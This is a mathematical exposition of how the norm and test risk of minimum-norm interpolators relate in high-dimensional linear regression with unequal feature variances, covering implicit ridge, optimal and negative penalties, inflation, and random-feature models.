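The hyperbola for interpolators was derived for isotropic features. When the data vary more in some directions than in others, the minimum-norm interpolator's norm and risk still have explicit formulas, but S and σ² no longer determine the curve relating norm to risk. The curve also depends on the directions in which the true coefficients are large, because a direction that adds a lot to the norm may add little to the risk, or the reverse.

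### Replacing a random matrix with a fixed one

With isotropic features, a symmetry argument gave the share of β* that lies in the span of the training vectors. That argument fails when the features' variance differs across directions, so we need another way to find the share.

The matrix P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects onto the span of the training inputs, so β_in = Pβ* and the signal adds β*ᵀPβ* to the squared norm. P depends on the random inputs, but in high dimensions a fixed matrix can replace it. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) calls two matrices A and B deterministically equivalent if the ratio of tr(AM) to tr(BM) tends to 1 as the matrices grow, for every sequence of test matrices M of bounded size. The signal's contribution to the squared norm is tr(PM) with M = β*β*ᵀ.

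P and its equivalent can have different eigenvalues. With isotropic features, the equivalent is tI, where I is the identity matrix and t = n/d. The eigenvalues of P are all 0 or 1 and those of tI are all t, but both matrices give tS for the squared length of β_in.

A simpler substitution, with Σ in place of the sample covariance XᵀX/n, works when n is much larger than d. But when n and d grow in proportion, the sample covariance does not in general converge to Σ, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out. In the running example at n = 250, all 500 eigenvalues of Σ are 1, whereas half the eigenvalues of the sample covariance are zero and the others range from about 0.17 to 5.8.

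### Where the implicit ridge comes from

Take the principal directions of the data as coordinates. Direction j has variance sⱼ and true coefficient β*ⱼ, and column j of X is √sⱼ zⱼ. Suppose the entries of all the vectors zⱼ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The diagonal entry Pⱼⱼ is the share of direction j that the span captures. If K₋ⱼ denotes XXᵀ computed without column j, the standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change gives

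Pⱼⱼ = sⱼqⱼ/(1 + sⱼqⱼ), where qⱼ = zⱼᵀK₋ⱼ⁻¹zⱼ.

Since zⱼ is independent of K₋ⱼ, qⱼ is close to the trace of K₋ⱼ⁻¹ when n is large. Leaving out one column among many hardly changes this trace, so every qⱼ is close to the same number, tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹). Call the reciprocal of that number κ. The captured share of direction j is then approximately

wⱼ = sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ).

The span has n dimensions, so the diagonal entries of P add up to n. This gives the equation that determines κ:

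Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) = n, or in matrix form tr(Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹) = n.

The left-hand side falls steadily from d to 0 as κ grows from zero, so the equation has exactly one solution when n < d. For isotropic features, κ = d/n − 1.

The share wⱼ has the same form as the factor by which ridge regression shrinks a coefficient, with κ in place of the penalty. Even without an added penalty, the interpolator captures most of each direction whose variance is well above κ and little of each direction whose variance is well below it. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, calls this regularisation "self-induced". Adding an explicit ridge penalty λ changes the equation to Σⱼwⱼ = n − λ/κ, which raises κ. Bach also shows that, for a given average variance, κ is largest when all directions have the same variance.

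### The two formulas

The noise part of the squared norm is still σ²tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹), and this trace is now 1/κ. Adding the signal's part gives the expected squared norm:

N = Σⱼ wⱼβ*ⱼ² + σ²/κ.

Wang and colleagues derive the same result in matrix form, N = β*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹β* + σ²/κ. They also remark that κ can be found from the noise part of the norm, whereas finding it otherwise usually requires solving the equation numerically.

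Apart from the label noise σ², the test error has two parts. One comes from shrinkage, because the interpolator recovers only wⱼβ*ⱼ on average in direction j, and the loss from this is sⱼ(1 − wⱼ)²β*ⱼ². The other comes from random errors in the fitted coefficients. Missed signal disturbs the fit just as label noise does, so the size of these errors is proportional to the test error E itself. They add E·df₂/n to the risk, where

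df₂ = Σⱼ wⱼ² = tr(Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²)

roughly counts the directions that the model fits. Solving for E gives

E = (Σⱼ sⱼ(1 − wⱼ)²β*ⱼ² + σ²)/(1 − df₂/n),

or, in matrix form, E = (κ²β*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β* + σ²)/(1 − df₂/n). With isotropic features df₂/n equals t, and both formulas reduce to the earlier ones.

The signal enters the two formulas with different weights. Since sⱼ(1 − wⱼ)² equals κwⱼ(1 − wⱼ), a squared coefficient β*ⱼ² adds wⱼβ*ⱼ² to the norm and κwⱼ(1 − wⱼ)β*ⱼ²/(1 − df₂/n) to the risk. For each unit that signal in direction j adds to the norm, it therefore adds

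κ(1 − wⱼ)/(1 − df₂/n)

to the risk. This rate is the same in every direction only if all the variances are equal. Otherwise it is higher in directions of low variance, where wⱼ is small. Hastie and colleagues build this dependence into their formulas for general covariance with two distributions over the eigenvalues of Σ. One counts the eigenvalues, and the other weights each eigenvalue by the share of β*'s squared length that lies in its direction. The risk depends on both.

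### How accurate the formulas are

Wang and colleagues prove the formula for the interpolator's norm in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. They assume that the feature vectors are Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent and have light tails. They also assume that the distribution of Σ's eigenvalues converges to a fixed distribution that is bounded above, and that the length of β* stays bounded. Bach proves the formula for the risk under nearly the same assumptions.

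Wang and colleagues prove a finite-n guarantee for ridge regression, assuming that the eigenvalues and the true coefficients follow power laws and that quadratic expressions in the features, xᵀAx, rarely stray far from their means. They take the second assumption from Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*. For any positive constants D and K, if λ is above n^(−K), then with probability at least 1 − n^(−D), the signal and noise parts of the norm each differ from their formulas by a relative error of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

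This theorem doesn't cover the interpolator, for which λ = 0. The full version in the paper's appendix also multiplies the error bound by ρ⁶, where ρ grows as λ shrinks. For isotropic features with n = 450 and λ = 50, ρ is at least 10, so the bound on the relative error is more than 47,000 times an unspecified constant. The theorem establishes how the error shrinks for a suitable penalty, but it gives no useful margin of error for a dataset of this size. The formulas themselves are much more accurate than the bound guarantees, as the small error in the isotropic noise term at n = 450 showed.

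### Two problems with the same norm

Suppose that 50 directions have variance 1 and 5,000 have variance 0.01, with n = 100 and σ² = 1. The equation for κ is

50/(1 + κ) + 50/(0.01 + κ) = 100,

and its solution is κ = 0.699. The interpolator captures 59% of each strong direction and 1.4% of each weak one. The weak directions still matter, because there are so many of them. Together they add approximately 50 times the identity matrix to XXᵀ, which is what a ridge penalty of 50 would do. Interpolating with all 5,050 features is therefore almost the same as ridge regression with λ = 50 on the 50 strong features alone, for which κ would be 0.707. Misiakiewicz and Saeed measure this kind of spread with a "regularized tail rank": λ plus the sum of the eigenvalues beyond some cut-off, divided by the largest of those eigenvalues. After the 50 strong directions it is 5,000, far more than the 100 training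 examples.

One possible signal has S = 10 and lies entirely in the strong directions, and another has S = 417 and lies entirely in the weak ones.

| | Strong directions, S = 10 | Weak directions, S = 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal part of N | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Noise part of N | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| N | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Signal part of R | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Noise part of R | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| E | 3.3 | 6.2 |
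| E if β̂ = 0 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

The two interpolators have the same norm and come from the same kind of inputs, sample size and noise. With the strong-direction signal, the test error is 3.3, far below the 11 from ignoring the features. With the weak-direction signal, the interpolator does worse than a predictor that ignores the features. If the signal is split between the two blocks while N stays at 7.3, the excess risk is between 2.3 and 5.2.

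This happens because signal in directions with variance far below κ acts almost exactly like label noise. Here, that signal adds 417 × 0.01 = 4.2 to the label variance. If we treat all of it as noise, the total noise variance is 5.2, and the formulas give N = 7.4 and E = 6.3, close to the correct 7.3 and 6.2.

The two problems have different values of S, which the isotropic hyperbola also depends on. In this example, knowing both N and S is enough to determine the risk, because together they determine how much signal is in each block. But if the data have three or more different variances, two signals can have the same S and N and still have different risks.

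Varying n traces a separate curve for each signal.

| n | κ | N, strong | R, strong | N, weak | R, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.61 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 11.0 | 0.85 | 16.8 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 19.1 | 0.30 | 47.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 33.1 | 0.32 | 103 | 3.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.010 | 106 | 1.00 | 301 | 3.2 |

With the strong-direction signal, the risk falls by a factor of about 16 between n = 50 and n = 500 while the norm quadruples. With the weak-direction signal, the norm rises almost a hundredfold over the table while the risk stays between 3.2 and 5.2. Both risks eventually rise without limit as n approaches the interpolation threshold of 5,050.

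### Close to the threshold

As n approaches d from below, κ shrinks to zero. Once κ is well below the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, wⱼ is approximately 1 − κ/sⱼ, and the equation for κ becomes d − κtr(Σ⁻¹) = n. Hence

κ ≈ (d − n)/tr(Σ⁻¹),

and the same expansion gives n − df₂ ≈ d − n. If the noise dominates, substituting these into the two formulas gives

N ≈ S + σ²tr(Σ⁻¹)/(d − n)

R ≈ σ²d/(d − n).

These are the least-squares formulas with n − d replaced by d − n. The ratio of R to N − S is again d/tr(Σ⁻¹), the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues of Σ, so the slope is the same on both sides of the threshold and does not depend on the signal.

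The two lines need not coincide, however. Carrying the expansion one step further shows that the interpolator's line lies above the least-squares line by

2σ²(d·tr(Σ⁻²)/tr(Σ⁻¹)² − 1).

This is zero for isotropic features and positive for all others. In the earlier version of the running example, half of the 500 eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.01, and the signal is spread evenly over the directions. At n = 490, κ is 0.00041, the squared norm is about 2,436 and the excess risk is 50.0. Least squares with the same norm has an excess risk of 48.0. The isotropic interpolator reached almost the same risk at this n with a squared norm of only 58.8.

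Without noise, a similar expansion gives

R ≈ (S − N)·d/tr(Σ⁻¹),

which extends the isotropic result R = S − N. So the signal moves the model down a line of slope −d/tr(Σ⁻¹) as its norm grows, and the noise moves it up a line of slope +d/tr(Σ⁻¹). The way the signal is spread over the directions affects how quickly N approaches S, but it no longer affects the slope.

### Power-law eigenvalues

In many real datasets the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix fall off gradually, without a sharp division into blocks. A common model is a power law, where the k-th largest eigenvalue is k^(−α). Wang and colleagues work out the relation for α = 1, so that the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/d. They treat the noise and the signal separately. Write N_noise and R_noise for the parts of N and R that come from noise, and N_sig and R_sig for the parts that come from the signal. For n close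 to d, they obtain

R_noise ≈ 2N_noise²/(d·N_noise − d²σ²).

The signal part depends on the true coefficients. If they all equal 1,

R_sig ≈ 2N_sig(d − N_sig)/d².

If the k-th coefficient is k^(−1/2), so that the signal is concentrated in the strong directions,

R_sig ≈ 2(tr(Σ) − N_sig)/(d√(1 − 2(tr(Σ) − N_sig))).

The printed version of this last formula has the opposite sign, which would make the risk negative, because N_sig is always smaller than S, which here equals tr(Σ). For coefficients that grow as k^(1/2), the formula is a quartic polynomial divided by a linear one.

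All of these are approximations for n near d. Wang and colleagues replace sums over the eigenvalues with integrals and keep only the first terms of a series for the logarithm. In the limit of large d, the noise formula exceeds the general formula above by about 1% at n = 0.99d and 8% at n = 0.95d. At n of about 0.69d, its denominator is zero and the predicted risk is infinite, while the general formula gives 2.6σ². Wang and colleagues plot the approximations against the general formulas and find the signal approximations accurate when N_sig is large, which means n near d.

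As n approaches d, the formulas reduce to the straight lines of the last section. The harmonic mean of the eigenvalues is 2/(d + 1), or about 2/d. When N_noise is large, R_noise is approximately 2N_noise/d, and each of the three signal formulas approaches 2(S − N_sig)/d.

To check the general formulas, Wang and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with d = 1,000, eigenvalues 1/k, true coefficients k^(−3/2) and noise variance 0.0004, and the simulated norms and risks followed the predicted curves. For the interpolator, the formulas give these values:

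| n | N | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.16 | 0.0026 |
| 300 | 1.25 | 0.0004 |
| 900 | 2.94 | 0.0037 |

Between n = 100 and n = 300 the risk falls by a factor of six, but the squared norm rises by only 8%. The first coefficient accounts for 1 of the total S = 1.20, and the interpolator has already learned most of it at n = 100. The later improvement comes from small corrections to the first few coefficients, which matter a great deal for a risk this low but hardly change the norm. In this range, a small error in N or in the assumed value of S would make it impossible to recover R.

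Wang and colleagues also tried df₂ and the related quantity df₁ = tr(Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹) as measures of model size in the same simulation. For an interpolator, df₁ equals n. The test risk still had its double-descent peak when plotted against either measure. They argue that neither can fully describe the risk because neither contains any information about the true coefficients.

The norm tracks the risk even less closely under steeper power laws. With α above 1 and a very large d, Bach finds that κ shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), so the noise part of the norm, σ²/κ, grows as n^α. The ratio df₂/n approaches 1 − 1/α, which makes the noise part of the risk σ²(α − 1), whatever n is. For α = 2, the noise adds about 4,000σ² to the squared norm at n = 100 and 16,000σ² at n = 200, but it adds σ² to the risk in both cases. The linear relation close to the threshold doesn't apply here, because n is far below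 d.

Such a spectrum violates Bach's assumptions because the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the typical one grows without limit, but his simulations still agreed with the formulas. *Dimension free ridge regression* (Cheng and Montanari, 2022) develops a theory that does not require n and d to be of similar size and applies it to minimum-norm interpolation with power-law eigenvalues.

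## Does a smaller norm mean a lower risk?

Whether a smaller norm means a lower risk depends on what made the norm smaller. So far the norm has changed mainly because n changed. Here we fix the training set and change the length of the fitted vector, with a ridge penalty or by multiplying it by a constant. With isotropic features and noisy labels, the interpolator is too long, and shortening it lowers the risk up to a point. When the signal lies in a few high-variance directions and d is much larger than n, the interpolator can be too short, and lengthening it lowers the risk.

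### Shortening the fit with a ridge penalty

For a fixed training set, a larger ridge penalty always gives a coefficient vector with a smaller norm. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, recall that the ridge solution minimises the training error among vectors with the same norm, so the penalty is a natural way to set the norm.

With isotropic features and large n and d, the formulas that Wang and colleagues give for ridge regression simplify. The fit behaves like wβ* plus random errors of total variance q, where w is a number between 0 and 1. Therefore

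N = w²S + q

R = (1 − w)²S + q.

The penalty fixes w through λ = (1 − w)(n − dw)/w, and q = dw²E/n. For an interpolator, w is t. Subtracting the two lines gives R = N + (1 − 2w)S, which extends the earlier relation for interpolators. A larger penalty lowers w, which reduces the random errors but increases the missed signal. In the running example this gives:

| λ | N, n = 250 | R, n = 250 | N, n = 450 | R, n = 450 |
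|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 18.0 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.88 | 10.3 | 4.08 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 5.74 | 6.8 | 3.16 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 6.10 | 3.8 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 7.62 | 1.1 | 6.16 |

At n = 450, a penalty of λ = 50 cuts the squared norm by more than half and the excess risk by two thirds. At n = 250, the same penalty helps only slightly, because the interpolator there has fitted much less noise. As λ increases beyond 50, β̂ keeps getting shorter, but the risk rises towards 10, its value when β̂ = 0.

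### One curve for each penalty

If λ stays fixed and n varies instead, the norm and the risk trace a curve, and each penalty has its own. Wang and colleagues eliminate n from the formulas and obtain an equation of third degree:

d(S − R − N)(S + R − N)² + 2λS[(S + R − N)² − 4SR] = 2dσ²[(R − N)² − S²].

With λ = 0, every term contains the factor S + R − N. Setting this factor to zero gives R = N − S, the least-squares line for n > d. Dividing out the factor leaves the hyperbola for interpolators. The two earlier results for isotropic features are therefore parts of the same cubic curve.

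With a very large λ, the terms that contain λ dominate, and the equation reduces to

R = (√S − √N)².

This is what happens when β̂ is a shortened copy of β*. Their lengths are √N and √S, so the distance between them is √S − √N, and a longer β̂ always has a lower risk along this curve. But the limit holds only if n grows along with λ, so that the random errors average out. At n = 250 and λ = 1,000, most of the squared norm of 0.61 comes from random errors. The limit would give a risk of 5.7 for that norm, and the actual risk is 7.6.

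### The best penalty puts every fit on one line

At λ = dσ²/S, which is 50 in the running example, the cubic has a very simple solution:

R = S − N.

Wang and colleagues note that this penalty also gives the lowest risk. As n grows from 250 to 450 to 1,000, the squared norm rises from 4.3 to 6.8 to 9.2, while the excess risk falls from 5.7 to 3.2 to 0.8. The risk no longer peaks at n = d. At n = 500, the unpenalised fit has an infinite expected risk, and the penalised fit has a risk of 2.7.

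A short proof works for any n and d. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and that β* is random, with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance S/d, so that its squared length averages S. Given the training data, β* still has a Gaussian distribution, the posterior, whose mean is exactly the ridge solution with λ = dσ²/S. The posterior mean has the lowest average squared error of any estimate computed from the data, so no other penalty can do better.

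Given the data, the error β* − β̂ averages to zero, because β̂ is the mean of the possible values of β*. Since β̂ depends only on the data, the product β̂ᵀ(β* − β̂) also averages to zero. On average, then, the estimate is at right angles to its own error, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

S = N + R.

The result also holds for a fixed β* if the features are Gaussian and isotropic. By the same symmetry as for the interpolator, N and R then depend on β* only through its squared length. Both are linear in the squared length, so a fixed vector with squared length S gives the same N and R as the random one. The noise need not be Gaussian either, because it affects N and R only through its variance.

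For a general covariance Σ, the posterior mean is the same ridge solution, and β̂ᵀΣ(β* − β̂) averages to zero for the same reason. Hence

R = (average of β*ᵀΣβ*) − (average of β̂ᵀΣβ̂).

The last term is the variance of the predictions x₀ᵀβ̂ on new inputs. The excess risk is therefore still a straight-line function, but of this variance instead of the norm of the coefficients. S − N is still the average squared distance from β̂ to β*, but that distance is no longer the excess risk. In the version of the running example where half of the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.01, with the signal spread evenly, n = 250 and λ = 50, the signal has variance 5.05 and the predictions have variance 3.18, so the excess risk is 1.87. The squared norm is 3.26, and S − N is 6.74, more than three times the excess risk.

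At the best penalty, and only there, adding σ² to both sides shows that the test error equals the variance of the labels minus the variance of the predictions. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the variance of the predictions, but finding the best penalty requires either the ratio S/σ² or a search with held-out labels, which we could use to measure the test error directly.

The argument also assumes that β* is equally likely to point in any direction. If some coefficients are typically larger than others, penalising them all equally no longer gives the posterior mean. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, prove that the best penalty weights each direction in inverse proportion to its average squared coefficient. The orthogonality argument holds again with that penalty.

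### Multiplying the fit by a constant

Rescaling is a cruder way to change the norm, since it keeps the direction of β̂ and changes only its length. The excess risk of cβ̂ is

c²E[β̂ᵀΣβ̂] − 2cE[β̂ᵀΣβ*] + β*ᵀΣβ*,

where E[·] means an average over training sets. This is a parabola in c, and its lowest point is at

c = E[β̂ᵀΣβ*]/E[β̂ᵀΣβ̂].

For the isotropic interpolator, the best multiplier is c = tS/N. In the running example at n = 250, c is 5/6. Multiplying the coefficients by c lowers their squared norm from 6 to 4.17 but the excess risk only from 6 to 5.83, while the best ridge penalty gives an excess risk of 5.74. At n = 450 the best multiplier is 0.5 and gives an excess risk of 5.5, much worse than the 3.16 of the best penalty. Near the threshold, the noise enters mostly through a few directions in which the training data barely vary, and ridge regression shrinks the coefficients along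 those directions much more than along the others.

The new squared norm and the new risk, 4.17 and 5.83, add up to 10, so they again satisfy R = S − N. At the best c, the average of β̂ᵀΣ(β* − β̂) is zero by construction, and the Pythagoras argument uses only this fact. With isotropic features, any fit whose length is right for its direction therefore lies on the line R = S − N. The vector is too long if N + R exceeds S and too short if the sum is below S.

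For the isotropic interpolator, N + R = S + 2σ²t/(1 − t), so scaling it up never lowers the risk. Without noise, no rescaling lowers the risk.

### When a longer vector predicts better

With unequal variances the interpolator shrinks the signal in each direction by the factor wⱼ = sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ), where κ is the implicit ridge. This can be too much shrinkage. In the formulas for general covariance, the best multiplier exceeds 1 exactly when

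Σⱼ sⱼwⱼ(1 − wⱼ)β*ⱼ² > E·df₂/n.

The left-hand side is large if the signal lies in directions that the interpolator has only partly recovered. The right-hand side is the contribution of the random errors, which is small if the model effectively fits few directions compared with n.

The earlier problem with 50 directions of variance 1, 5,000 directions of variance 0.01, n = 100 and σ² = 1 satisfies the condition when the signal lies in the strong directions. The interpolator recovers only 59% of each strong coefficient. Multiplying its coefficients by 1.45, the best multiplier, raises the squared norm from 7.3 to 15.3 and lowers the excess risk from 2.30 to 1.48. With the signal in the weak directions, the interpolator has the same squared norm of 7.3 but its best multiplier is 0.05, so the norm alone doesn't determine whether scaling the coefficients up or down would lower the risk.

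Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, proves that multiplying the interpolator by a constant c above 1, which he calls inflation, lowers the test error for a broad class of covariances. The result requires Gaussian inputs and a ratio d/n that grows without limit. After the features are rescaled so that their average variance is 1, no eigenvalue of their covariance may exceed a small fraction of d/n. The true coefficients must also line up with the high-variance directions better than a random vector would, by a margin that grows with the noise. Under these conditions, every c between 1 and 2c* − 1 gives a lower test error than the plain interpolator, where c* is the best multiplier.

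The improvement can still vanish as n grows. It remains a fixed percentage only if some eigenvalues are of order d/n and a substantial part of the signal lies in their directions. If all of the signal lies in these directions, there are few of them compared with n, and each has variance qd/n, then Freeman's approximation for the best multiplier is 1/q. This makes sense because the interpolator recovers only a share q of each of these coefficients here.

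The constants in the theorem are very restrictive. It requires the average recovered share, weighted by how much of the signal variance each direction carries, to be below 1/216, or about half a per cent. In the example above, the share is 59%, far outside what the theorem covers, yet inflation still helps. The experiments also go well beyond the theorem:

- In simulations where every pair of features has correlation 0.1 and all true coefficients are equal, inflation lowered the error with Gaussian features and also with chi-squared, Laplace and exponential ones.
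- On 2,000 random Fourier features of MNIST digits, the best multiplier gave a slightly lower test error than the best ridge penalty, which was negative (p = 0.03). Both always beat the plain interpolator.
- Freeman also tried two gene-expression datasets, one of leukaemia samples (n = 248, d = 12,625) and one of breast tissue (n = 85, d = 456). Inflation did not always beat a negative penalty there.
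- On a dataset of gene expression in rat livers, inflation did not help.

We cannot choose c directly from the training set, because the interpolator already fits it. Freeman splits the data into many parts, fits an interpolator to each part except one, adds these interpolators together, and estimates c by regressing the held-out labels on the sum's predictions. The interpolators are added instead of averaged because, in this regime, each recovers a share of the signal proportional to the small amount of data it was fitted to. The probability that the resulting predictor falls short of the promised percentage improvement tends to zero. Freeman also shows that correcting the shrinkage fully in every direction gives an unbiased estimator whose error diverges.

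### Negative ridge penalties

A negative ridge penalty also lengthens the coefficient vector. Ridge regression multiplies the component of the interpolator β̂ along each principal direction of the training sample by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the corresponding singular value of X. When λ is negative, this factor is greater than 1 and is largest where s is smallest, whereas inflation multiplies every component by the same factor.

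Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero...*, began with the rat-liver data, which have 64 rats and 3,116 genes. Predicting clinical measurements from 50 randomly chosen genes required a clearly positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements and nearly best for four others. Freeman describes the same analysis as showing that a positive penalty helps, which is true of only some of the measurements. They then simulated 64 examples with equally correlated features and equal true coefficients. The best penalty was negative from about 600 features upwards and was −150 at 1,000 features.

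They attribute this to the many low-variance directions, which act as an implicit ridge penalty. They prove that adding q random features of variance λ/q and taking the minimum-norm interpolator gives the same result as ridge regression with penalty λ, in the limit of large q. If this built-in penalty is larger than the best one, a negative explicit penalty removes the excess. For isotropic features plus pure-noise features, Ullah and Welsh find that the best explicit penalty is dσ²/S minus the built-in one.

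In the example with 50 strong directions, the rule gives a best penalty of 5 − 50 = −45. But 5,000 weak directions are too few for the limit to be accurate. The smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is about 40, so the risk diverges as the penalty approaches about −40. The general formulas hold for negative penalties above that point, and they give a best penalty of about −33.

| Fit, n = 100, signal in the strong directions | N | R |
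|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 50 | 3.8 | 3.60 |
| Interpolator | 7.3 | 2.30 |
| Interpolator multiplied by 1.45 | 15.3 | 1.48 |
| Ridge, λ = −33 | 24.6 | 1.31 |

Here each longer vector has a lower risk, although the squared length of β* is only 10. Much of the extra length is noise in the weak directions, where it hardly affects predictions.

Divergence is a danger in practice. In the MNIST experiment of Kobak and colleagues, with 64 images and 2,000 random features, the best penalty was about −80 on average over the 80 training sets whose smallest squared singular value was above 100. For the other 20 training sets, the risk had sharp peaks at penalties between −100 and 0.

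Wu and Xu show when the best penalty is positive or negative as n and d grow in proportion. With d above n and no noise, it is negative if the average squared coefficient increases with the variance of the direction, and positive if it decreases. Enough noise makes it positive in either case. With n above d, the best penalty is never negative if test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) covers the case where the distributions differ, and Freeman cites it for the finding that a negative penalty can then be best even with n above d, or with isotropic training data.

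Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, reach a similar conclusion without requiring n and d to be proportional. Their upper bounds on the risk contain a non-negative λ only in the sum of λ and the small eigenvalues of Σ, so the two are interchangeable. When a few large eigenvalues precede a long, flat tail and the signal is strong compared with the noise, a negative λ cancels part of the tail's effect, which reduces the bias and barely increases the variance. The bounds are accurate only up to constant factors, so they do not locate the best penalty the way the exact formulas do.

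These benefits all concern error on new inputs. When error is instead measured on fresh labels at the training inputs, Timmermans and Alvarez's equation for the best penalty has only positive solutions if there is any noise. The interpolator captures all the signal at those inputs, so there is no excess shrinkage to undo.

A larger norm can therefore go with a lower or a higher risk, depending on what one varies, even within a single problem. In the example with 50 strong directions, inflating the vector, using a negative penalty above −33 or raising n from 100 to 500 increases the norm and lowers the risk. Doubling the noise variance increases both, raising the squared norm from 7.3 to 8.8 and the excess risk from 2.30 to 2.52.

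## Does the relation hold for random-feature models and small neural networks?

For a random-feature model with more features than data points, the relation is simpler than for linear regression. As the number of features changes, the excess risk increases linearly with the squared norm. With fewer features than data points, the curve bends, and a model can have a much higher risk than one with the same norm and more features than data points. For trained neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments, and whether the relation holds depends on which norm one measures.

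### A linear model on random features

A random-feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer in which only the output layer is trained. Each of the p hidden units has a fixed random weight vector wⱼ and maps an input x to a number φ(x, wⱼ), for instance the positive part of wⱼᵀx. The prediction is the sum of aⱼφ(x, wⱼ)/√p over the hidden units, and minimum-norm least squares determines the coefficients aⱼ. N is now the expected squared length of the vector a.

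Such a feature, φ(x, w), is a random mixture of fixed underlying directions. It is a sum of terms, each a function of x multiplied by a function of w. The functions of x are the underlying directions and play the role that the d input features had before, while the random w determines how much each contributes. There may be infinitely many directions. If there are finitely many, m denotes their number.

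Instead of varying n with fixed features, we now vary p with fixed training data, as when an engineer widens a network. Bach points out that the prediction problem varies in most of Hastie and colleagues' analysis of linear regression, so the analysis does not trace a double-descent curve for a single problem.

### Above the threshold, a straight line

Let Z be the n × p matrix of feature values at the training inputs, divided by √p. For p above n, the squared norm of the fit is yᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y. ZZᵀ is an average over the p features, so it converges to a fixed n × n kernel matrix K as p grows. In that limit the model is the minimum-norm interpolator on all the underlying directions, with squared norm N_∞ and excess risk R_∞. The formulas for general covariance already give both.

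Now let p be finite, and suppose that the features are Gaussian for given inputs. The formula for the average inverse that gave the least-squares norm also applies here, and the average of (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ is K⁻¹p/(p − n − 1). Therefore

N = N_∞ · p/(p − n − 1).

For the risk, take the p feature values of a new input. They are a fixed linear combination of the training inputs' feature values plus a remainder that is independent of them. The combination produces exactly the prediction of the infinitely wide model. The remainder adds a random error with mean zero and variance vN/p, where v is the average variance of the remainder, so

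R = R_∞ + vN/p.

Eliminating p gives

R = R_∞ + (v/(n + 1))(N − N_∞).

This holds for any fixed training set, as an average over the random features. The quantity v is also the average squared distance of a new example from the span of the training examples in the space of underlying directions. The trace of K⁻¹ is a sum of n terms of about 1/v each, and for large n it equals 1/κ, where κ is the implicit ridge of the infinitely wide model. So v/(n + 1) is close to κ, and

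R = R_∞ + κ(N − N_∞).

Wang and colleagues, who write λₙ for κ, prove that this line holds in the limit, even for non-Gaussian features, provided that certain quadratic expressions in the features stay close to their means. For finite-size models with a ridge penalty, they bound the error only for the noise part of the norm and leave the signal part to later work. Bach's formulas for random projections contain the same risk. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) derives exact risk formulas for other random features, with noisy labels and a random selection of waves, at finite sizes and in the limit.

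The slope κ depends only on n and on the variances of the underlying directions, which do not change as the network gets wider. It is roughly 1/tr(K⁻¹), which one can compute from the training inputs without labels. If the squared norms at two widths differ by 10, the excess risks differ by about 10κ, so the norm ranks the widths correctly and gives the size of the difference. It does not determine the level R_∞, which has to be obtained separately.

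If the m underlying directions all have variance 1, then κ = (m − n)/n and the line becomes

R = ((m − n)/n)N + ((2n − m)/(m − n))σ².

The relation no longer depends on the true squared norm S, so here N and σ² are enough to determine R. In the running example, with its 500 isotropic features as the underlying directions and n = 250, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so R = N at every width above 250. Both are 36 with 300 random features, 12 with 500, and 6 in the limit of infinite width.

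When the variances are k^(−α) with α above 1, the slope is approximately (n/C)^(−α), where C = π/(α sin(π/α)). For α = 1.5 this is 0.0038 at n = 100 and 0.0013 at n = 200. A given increase in the squared norm therefore raises the risk about a third as much when the data are doubled, so one can't compare norms across datasets of different sizes without correcting for this.

### Below the threshold, a bend

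With p below n, the features span only p directions, and the model cannot represent the rest of the signal. Call the variance of this missing part B. It acts like extra label noise, as it did for omitted features in least squares, and for large n and p

R = B + p(σ² + B)/(n − p).

Widening the model lowers B but raises the factor p/(n − p), so whether the risk falls or rises depends on the covariance. Bach observes that with isotropic directions, B falls so slowly that the risk rises from the start. In Bach's simulations with 200 examples and variances proportional to 1/k, the bias alone fell and then rose, diverging at the threshold.

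For isotropic directions, B = (1 − p/m)S and the norm is

N = p²S/(m(m − p)) + (σ² + B)p²/((m − p)(n − p)).

The first term is the squared length of the best possible coefficients on the p features, and the second is fitted noise, which includes the missing signal. Wang and colleagues also give a polynomial that links the signal parts of R and N on this branch. The polynomial relies on a version of the norm formula that has n where their general formula has p. With unlimited data, that version would make the signal part of the norm go to zero, even though the fitted coefficients converge to a nonzero vector. The numbers here come from the general formula. The two versions agree as p approaches n.

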